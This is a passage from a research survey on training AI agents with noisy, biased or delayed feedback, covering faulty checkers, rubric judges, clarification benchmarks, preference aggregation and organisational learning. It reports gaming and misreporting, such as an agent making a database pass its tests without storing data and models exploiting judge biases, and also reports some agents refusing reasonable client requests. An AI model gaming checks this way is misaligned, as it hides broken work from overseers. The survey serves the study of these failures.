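Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged a result in which a model seemed to learn well from an answer key that was supposedly all wrong. They rechecked the key and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were in an unexpected format. Once they removed the correct answers from the key, a model trained on it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting a box around its answer.

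The wrong answers in this key were the model's own earlier mistakes, so training rewarded errors that the model already tended to make. This systematic error helps explain why the damage was greater than in the experiments with random reversals. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the same kind of wrong answer but found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the key was wrong. Some combinations of model and subject withstood 70%, while others deteriorated at 50%.

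Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to write database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Much of the evidence that models tolerate noisy rewards also comes from one model family, Qwen. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, but if random rewards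 can improve a model's score on a test, its improvement on that test with noisy rewards is weak evidence that noise is harmless.

### Why systematic errors are worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. More attempts average out the noise but not the bias. Training then makes the problem worse by shifting the agent towards answers that score well, including those that benefit from the bias.

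Suppose a checker passes every answer that contains the word "Certainly" and grades the rest correctly. At first the model gets 20% of its answers right, and 2% of its answers contain the word. The checker looks excellent because its false-positive rate is only about 2%. But answers with the word always score 1, while the others average 0.2, so training makes the word more common. Eventually almost every answer contains it and scores 1. Scores within each group of answers then no longer differ, so the model has nothing left to learn from. More data wouldn't help, because it would make the pattern easier to pick up.

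In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different faults to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker and 64.3% with a checker that passed any answer containing "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% with one that passed any answer containing "python".

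The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can write "Certainly" and then do the sum correctly. To produce "python", the model began writing computer code and making up its output, so training strengthened a habit that led to wrong answers.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the model. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, while in another it accepted near misses on one side only. The second checker made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

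Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, because right answers in Chinese still earned rewards.

Some systematic false positives also do little damage, because the model never learns to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete program tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. Other models did learn to exploit such errors. When a judge model gave credit for phrases that typically introduce reasoning, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

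Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. In the milder cases, where learning had only stalled, using it on every tenth step restored most of the lost progress. To prevent the "python" kind of collapse, they had to use it on every second step. An accurate check may therefore be worth having even if developers can run it only occasionally.

### The database that stored nothing

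A *proxy* is something people measure in place of what they want. Passing tests is a proxy for working software, and first-week sales are one for a product's success. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent raises its score on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the test requested it. Ion Stoica, one of the paper's authors, also presented the case at a conference, according to *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026).

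Krentsel and colleagues identify two separate faults. A *requirement gap* exists when the written requirements fail to capture what people want. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever values its users supply. A *model gap* exists when the test assumes conditions that differ from those in real use. The test used predictable values, while real users store values that no formula can reproduce. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.)

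Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick, but the written requirements would still have been incomplete. A database might pass the improved test by keeping its data in temporary memory, then lose everything when the computer restarts.

An *evaluation gap* also arises when a test fails to enforce a written requirement. A formal proof that the program meets its requirements can close this gap but not the other two, because it takes the requirements and the assumed conditions as given. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people generally can't be sure they have closed those two, since they often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and the world keeps changing.

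Reward hacking can happen without any change to an agent's weights. An agent that keeps rewriting a program until it passes a fixed test is searching for anything that passes. Human programmers also work towards tests, but they make far fewer attempts and usually know what their organisation uses a database for. A second agent's review may not help if that agent reads the same incomplete requirements.

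The proposed remedy is to watch how the software behaves in use and revise the requirements and tests accordingly. This brings back delay, because evidence that a proxy is faulty may arrive long after the agent has finished.

### Judge models and scoring rubrics

Much useful work has no automatic check. For example, a program can't test whether medical advice is clear, complete and sensible. In such cases, developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's work, and give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria.

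*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate a score from a rubric. The judge decides whether each criterion is true of the answer. The answer earns the weight of every desirable feature it has and every undesirable feature it avoids, and the software divides the sum by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for mentioning dehydration, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding an unsafe dose. An answer that mentions dehydration and avoids the unsafe dose, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor, scores 7/10, or 0.7.

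The quality of this reward depends heavily on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three leading models. On medical answers, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, and nearly all its errors were too generous. The panel is also imperfect, as its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, about as well as human graders agree with one another.

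The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its judge and measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or credited a claim that the answer only implied.

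On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. A model can therefore learn something useful from rubric rewards, at least for a while, and a better judge makes the improvement last longer.

A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric, however. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of the medical questions when it compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain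 and only 8.6% to checking for errors and unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, misapplying the rubric creates an evaluation gap, and leaving accuracy out of the rubric creates a requirement gap. Better judges can narrow only the evaluation gap. The evidence for the requirement gap is less certain because the judges without a rubric were also language models, each set-up had only one training run, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem.

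The time a model takes to exploit a judge also varies. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave judges eight biases. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but did not exploit the other two. A short training run might therefore make a biased judge look safe.

Developers have several partial defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one method that repairs faults in rubrics before training begins and another, Rubric Dropout, that removes random criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Gupta and Joshi report that additional training for one judge prevented all eight collapses caused by its false positives, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

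### When the task leaves something out

Even a perfect checker can't help an agent that doesn't know what its user wants. Suppose someone asks for "a suitable summary" of a file when they want a count of its lines. The agent can look for clues, guess, or ask the user. Asking gets it feedback before it does the work instead of after.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when instructions are vague or incomplete. They wrote full instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made six more versions of each in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs.

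Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear background information made agents use more computing as they searched for what they needed. Unclear restrictions lowered completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs in which the agent followed the restrictions fell by 73 points. In these cases the agent finishes the job and nothing appears wrong, although it may have opened files that were off limits.

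That last figure reflects poor instructions more than bad judgment by the agents, because in half of those tasks nobody had told the agent about the restriction. Agents also rarely realised there was something to ask. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every request for clarification would have helped agents finish some incomplete tasks but would not have prevented most of the violations.

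In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how agents decide whether to ask. They removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about those details. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within three tries, both when it had every detail and when it had to ask for the missing ones. It also shows the percentage of missing details each model obtained by asking.

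| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, must ask | Details obtained | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, must ask | Details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

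The models could do most of these tasks when they had the details, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain the drop. But the study's design makes the drop look dramatic, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, and one missing detail was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each of four details would get all four only 41% of the time.

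Many of the missing details also became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the instructions alone. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these details.

Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that in 100 sessions with incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. By then, a wrong assumption may already have affected many steps.

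Agents also tend to ask about the wrong things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents unclear instructions for managing computer systems. The agents asked more often when they didn't know which item to act on, such as which of several code branches to delete, but not when the purpose was vague or a mistake would do more damage. A vague purpose doesn't suggest a specific question the way a missing target does.

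The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. In the same study, one model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in the OpenCode harness. But when Scale AI, the company behind HiL-Bench, later tested three commercial coding agents with built-in tools for asking questions, it found that the agents seldom used them. In some cases, the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

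Trinh and colleagues argue that standard tests contribute to the problem. Most give complete instructions and score only the final result, so an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asks. Trinh and colleagues instead rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on one of two kinds of task also helped with the other. *CLEAT* (2026) reports similar success with an agent that learned to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with clear instructions.

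## What happens when the people giving feedback disagree

Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent on ratings from its staff. The sales team wants long replies that mention other products, while the support team wants short ones that close the case. Averaging over more raters removes random errors, such as wrong clicks, but not the disagreement between the teams. If 60% of all staff favour the long reply, the company can estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points with 100 raters and about 1 point with 10,000, but it still won't know which reply the agent should write. A more capable agent could predict each team's reaction better, but it would still have to choose which team to satisfy.

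*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data that rejects treating all disagreement among raters as measurement error. Raters may also disagree because they read an ambiguous sentence differently or hold different values.

### How a reward model combines ratings

Developers often collect human feedback as comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The training software then fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards answers with high scores. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y is

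P(X over Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

where r is the score and exp(r) means e to the power r. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. The software looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. The formula assumes that one set of scores holds for everybody and attributes all disagreement to chance.

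Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C wins 40% against A and none against B, an average of 20%. The reward model's fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so it ranks B first although most raters prefer A.

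| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 points, but each reply's predicted average win rate is exactly right. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against all the others, and the software's fit keeps improving until the predicted average matches the observed one. The reply with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest score. More raters wouldn't change this, because the percentages in the example are already exact.

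*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the same thing happens in general. The fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to the average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Real training can depart from these conditions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two and B wins one, so A would come first. A real reward model also uses the same weights to score every answer, so changing one score affects others. Even a simple model of this kind can rank an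 answer below one that every rater likes less.

The ranking also depends on which answers the raters see. Everyone in the example ranks C just below B, as they might if C were a clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding C makes B the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

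B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last, but that depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% give A 10 points and B 9, while the 40% give B 10 and A 0. The averages are 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the 60% instead give B only 1 point and the 40% give A 9, the averages are 9.6 for A and 4.6 for B. The raters rank the options identically in both cases, so we can't tell from their comparisons which case we are in. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has.

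One example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and rate down any mention of a grant for low-income students. Training on these ratings makes the chatbot stop mentioning the grant, which spares most users a small annoyance but badly hurts the few who need the money.

They also used real data to test the effect of conflicting standards. In one dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set of ratings and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

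*Distributional preference learning*, the method that gives the paper its name, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters may have used different standards, even if nobody recorded who used which. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. But this gives great weight to whoever objects most, which is itself a choice about whose standard should prevail.

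### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every such problem. His theorem covers rules that accept any set of individual rankings of three or more options and return one consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
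- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, because adding C reversed the order of A and B. Head-to-head majority votes satisfy all three conditions but don't always produce a consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

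Under the theorem, some rules can still be better than others, and groups can sometimes decide well. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works when the options lie along a scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, as might happen with limits on building height. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use reliable information about how strongly people feel, or agents that give different answers to different people.

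When raters disagree, more data or a larger reward model can't remove the need for a trade-off. Developers often make this trade-off without noticing, because it follows from the formula they use to fit the scores. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different formulas correspond to different voting rules and handle disagreement differently.

### Raters who want to steer the result

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem in the 1970s. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

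In the example, A's supporters could pretend to prefer C to B. This lowers B's average win rate without affecting A's. If a third of A's supporters do it, B's rate falls from 70% to 60%, level with A's, and one more false report makes A the winner.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who know that their feedback will shape the agent. They proved that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make one existing training method produce an agent that is almost useless to the group. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about some feature that nobody cares about. Methods that remove every incentive to lie can also serve the group poorly. With k raters, any such method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit.

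One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, such as reply length. Suppose five raters want replies of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 words. The mean is 250 and the median is 200. If the last rater claims to want 2,000 words, the mean jumps to 550 but the median stays at 200. The method removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but its guarantee assumes that the agent can adjust each feature independently.

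These are mathematical results about what raters could do, not measurements of how often they misreport. A sales team that knows its ratings will determine how the company's agent treats customers has much more reason to misreport than paid strangers comparing anonymous answers, who have little.

### How often experts disagree

Experts who share a goal can also disagree about how well a piece of work meets it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported on the 2021 one.

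| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected splits if both decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees split on 27%.

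The previous section measured a checker by J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. If we treat one committee's 2021 decisions as correct, the other committee has a J of about 0.35. An agent could learn from this signal, but slowly. The committees also agreed least about which papers were best. If the conference had accepted only the papers that its committees chose for talks and special mention, about 3% of the total, each committee would have rejected nearly nine in ten of the other's choices.

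Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, the shared and individual parts were about equal. Cortes and Lawrence call the individual part subjective, but it could include careless reading as well as differences in standards. Adding reviewers would average out the carelessness but would only measure the differences in standards more precisely.

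Both causes seem to have played a part in 2021. Some committees missed a faulty proof that the other committee found, while others disagreed about the value of a contribution. The organisers then showed the committees' chairs the other set of reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in only 7% they said that the other committee was right.

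More agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers only by counting their references. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as a reason not to rely on blind peer review to measure how good agents are at research.

### One agent, several people

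Disagreement also affects agents at run time, when several people instruct the same agent. The usual chat format has only one user role, so the software merges everyone's messages under it, with names attached. Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that training on single users gives a model no rule for settling conflicts. It may therefore favour whoever writes most forcefully or appears most often in the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

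An experiment with 26 models tested whether they could apply a rule for resolving disagreements when they had one. In one task, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the agent knows that the higher authority should prevail. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when they were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%. The conflicting cases also required the agent to work out which requests to refuse, and this added difficulty may explain part of the drop.

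In another task, the agent had to keep confidential data from people with no right to see it, and it did this less well as they kept asking. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of requests to 91.1 in the tenth.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that represent one person in dealings with another whose interests may conflict. For example, a car's owner tells the agent not to accept less than $12,000, and a buyer offers $11,500 and threatens to walk away. An agent used to pleasing whoever it is talking to may accept. Nine of 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of trials, but three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own client. Special instructions and extra training reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. Li works for a company that sells agents of this kind. Customers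 have also talked shop-running agents into discounts (see the section on management work).

### Separate answers, explicit rules and named deciders

When people want different things, an agent can sometimes tailor its answers to each of them. If half of users benefit only from answer X and the other half only from answer Y, any policy that treats everyone the same satisfies half of them on average, while an agent that knows each user's type can satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method for groups that may overlap.

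A test of the proposed method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. It divided the benefit each group would get from its best single policy by the benefit the group actually received. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under a method that treated everyone alike, meaning the group received about 78% of the benefit of its best single policy. Under the proposed method, the ratio averaged 1.08, or about 93% of that benefit.

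Choosing between four coffees is much simpler than most work people want agents to do. Developers must also specify the groups in advance, and the agent must know who belongs to which. Separate answers can't help when one decision applies to everyone, such as a city's limit on building height. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal answers may also reinforce users' existing views.

If everyone must share one policy, developers can still choose the voting rule deliberately. *Nash learning* looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of comparisons, on average, against any rival policy. In the worked example, that policy always chooses A, and in the three-way cycle it chooses each option a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, under a Bradley–Terry model of each rater, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit.

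Nash learning has flaws of its own. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that if this penalty is too weak, extra support for an answer can make the agent less likely to give it. The result can also depend on the order in which developers train on batches of feedback. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, avoids both problems. But under that method, adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely.

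*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that models a jury of individual raters and lets developers swap one voting rule for another. This makes the choice of rule explicit, but developers still have to decide which one to use. With the same ratings, B wins under the Borda count and A wins under Nash learning, so people who know the likely results have reason to argue about the rule instead of the outcome.

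An organisation can also name who decides. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a harness that gives each user a level in a strict hierarchy of authority. This suits a dispute between a chief executive and an engineer, but not one between two managers of equal rank. Yang and colleagues found in their tests that agents make mistakes even when the hierarchy is clear. They say they are not recommending the ranking they used. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest an agent's decisions, because relying on seniority alone could entrench existing power.

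Naming a decision-maker gives the agent one standard to follow, but the people who are overruled still judge the outcome by their own standards. In public policy, people often dispute who should decide as well as what to do. Researchers have proposed using votes as a reward signal and having AI systems mediate public deliberation. The section on policy work examines these proposals.

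## What research on organisations found about slow and unclear feedback

Companies had to learn from late and unclear results long before AI agents did. Management researchers have used simulations, laboratory games and factory visits to study how well companies do this. Some of the problems they found would affect any learner, while others depend on human memory, careers or pay.

### A simulated organisation

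In *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, Rahmandad (2008) simulated an organisation that learns by trial and error. In each period it takes one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Its payoff depends on that action and on the K actions before it, so K measures the delay. The best strategy is to take action 0 for K periods and then action 2 once. Action 0 might stand for a quarter spent training staff, and action 2 for opening a new service. With this strategy the organisation earns nothing for K periods and 1 in the next, so its average payoff can't exceed 1/(K + 1). With a delay of four periods, the limit is 0.2.

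An action's value depends on what came before it, so the organisation keeps a separate estimate for each action after each possible history. With three actions there are 3ᴷ possible histories, which is 3 when K is 1, 81 when K is 4 and 729 when K is 6. The organisation updates its estimates by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates an action's value as its payoff plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

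The time the organisation took to settle into a pattern closely followed the curve 10.8 × exp(0.964K), so each extra period of delay multiplied the learning time by about 2.6. Learning time grew nearly as fast as the number of histories. On this curve, learning takes 28 periods when K is 1 and about 3,500 when K is 6.

In ten sample runs with K at 4, each lasting 40,000 periods, every organisation settled into a repeating cycle of actions, but only one found the best cycle. Rahmandad explains that the early steps of a long-term strategy look worthless until the organisation has experienced its benefits. An organisation that takes action 0 twice and earns nothing tends to try something else before it reaches the payoff.

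Organisations did much better when they explored more. When they spent the first 60% of each run choosing at random among actions they had already tried, 96% found the best strategy with K at 4, and 84% did with K at 6. But they also chose more consistently after exploring, so exploration may not explain all of the improvement. Under the usual settings, only 12% of organisations that began with correct estimates counted as following the best strategy, because random departures kept interrupting it. Some of the original failure therefore came from random behaviour rather than poor learning.

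The exploration also lasted 2,400 periods with K at 4, or 600 years if each period is a quarter. The best strategy could still be learned despite the delay, but learning it took far more trials than a real company could run.

### When the learner misjudges the delay

The simulated organisation kept track of every past action that could matter, but real managers may not know how far back to look. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) studied this problem in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, using a simulated decision-maker who divides resources among several activities. In their example, a plant manager divides workers' time among production, maintenance and process improvement. Production work raises output almost at once, maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement takes longest. The manager credits each month's output to the earlier decisions that seem to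 have caused it.

The researchers tried four learning rules. Under the simplest, the manager gives more time to whatever preceded high output. Another makes small random changes and keeps those that help. A third expands the activities that have tended to rise and fall with output. The most sophisticated fits a formula to all past data and calculates the best division of time. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman explain in an early version of the work, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, that this last rule starts with the correct form of the formula and only has to estimate its numbers. The task was also easy because there was one best division of time, and results got steadily worse further away from it.

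Under all four rules, a manager who faced no delays or knew their length reliably found the best division. When the manager misjudged the delays, learning slowed greatly, and in many cases the manager either kept changing the division or settled on a worse one.

Suppose the manager moves some time from production to process improvement in January. Output falls immediately, then rises above its old level in July. A manager who thinks improvement takes two months will judge the January decision by March's low output and credit the July rise to whatever happened in May. The bandit theorems described earlier avoid this problem by assuming that every result is labelled with the decision that produced it.

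A long wait doesn't always impair learning, however. In the 16-day experiment reported in *Causal Learning With Delays Up to 21 Hours*, people learned a causal relationship about equally well whether the effect came immediately or 3, 9 or 21 hours later. They had only one relationship to learn, whereas the plant manager has three activities with overlapping effects.

### Capability traps

The plant manager's problem comes from a real company. In a 2002 study of process improvement, Repenning and Sterman found that managers could meet a production target either by investing in maintenance and better processes or by pressing people to work harder. Pressure raised output quickly, partly because workers skipped maintenance to make time for production. The machines became less reliable only later, and managers responded to the new shortfall with more pressure.

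This is a *capability trap*. Rahmandad and colleagues recount that managers in this position came to believe that pressure worked, their workers were lazy and process improvement was useless. The managers' experience seemed to confirm all three beliefs, even when the beliefs were false.

In *Why myopic policies persist?*, Rahmandad describes similar traps in other kinds of work. A software company that spends too little time on development has more bugs to fix later, which leaves even less time for development. Cutting planned maintenance saves money at first, but restoring it costs money for a long time before breakdowns decline.

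His model also reveals a cause other than delay. Suppose a company spends a share f of its budget on a design department and the rest on making products. Its long-run capability is proportional to (1 − f) × E, where E is the efficiency of the production spending. Without a design department, the company solves problems as they arise, with an efficiency of 1. A department that takes 5% of the budget might be too small to improve on this, while one that takes 20% might raise efficiency to 1.5. The company then scores 1 with no department, 0.95 with the small one and 1.2 with the large one. If it tries the small department first, it will get accurate feedback but conclude that design is a waste of money, even if it waits for the full results, because the experiment was too small.

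Favouring quick returns can be a sensible choice, even when it looks like a trap. A company that earns more this year has more to invest next year, and one that waits for a long-term project to pay off may lose its customers first. When Rahmandad added growth and competition to the model, the best strategy shifted towards quick returns, sometimes completely. *Time delays, competitive interdependence, and firm performance* describes another exception, in which delays made competitive moves seem less rewarding, so companies made too few of them. This failure of learning could still raise profits, because rivals spent less on fighting one another.

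### An experiment with delayed profits

Case studies like these can't easily separate the effect of delay from everything else that happens in a factory. Rahmandad and Gary (2023) tested that effect directly in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* by asking people to run a simulated service company. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a 2018 conference paper that appears to be an earlier version, describes one such experiment in detail.

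Participants set pay and the structure of jobs for 24 simulated quarters, repeated this four times, and then chose a final strategy. A "low road" of cheap labour and simple, standardised jobs brought quick profits. A "high road" of better pay, training and more complex work was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money at first. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to short or long delays, and to steady or noisy results. They recruited 859 people, of whom 249 passed a strict screening test and completed the task attentively.

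Longer delays pushed people towards the low road and made their final strategies less profitable. When delays were short, noise reduced performance a little under half as much as long delays did. When delays were long, adding noise made almost no difference, perhaps because people had already moved towards the low road. Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in performance.

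The participants had a financial incentive to find the best long-term strategy and no careers at stake in the simulated company. Delay had an effect even without quarterly bonuses and the hope of promotion, which may make managers more short-sighted.

In their published study, Rahmandad and Gary compared general participants with experienced managers and found that longer delays led both groups towards strategies with quick returns. Managers were more confident in their prior beliefs, so they did worse than the general participants when those beliefs did not hold in the simulated company.

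Delay could also make people's strategies more alike, whereas in the 2008 simulation it made organisations more different. This is probably because the simulated organisations had no shared beliefs about business and no obvious quick reward to attract them all, so early luck sent them in different directions.

### Learning the wrong lesson

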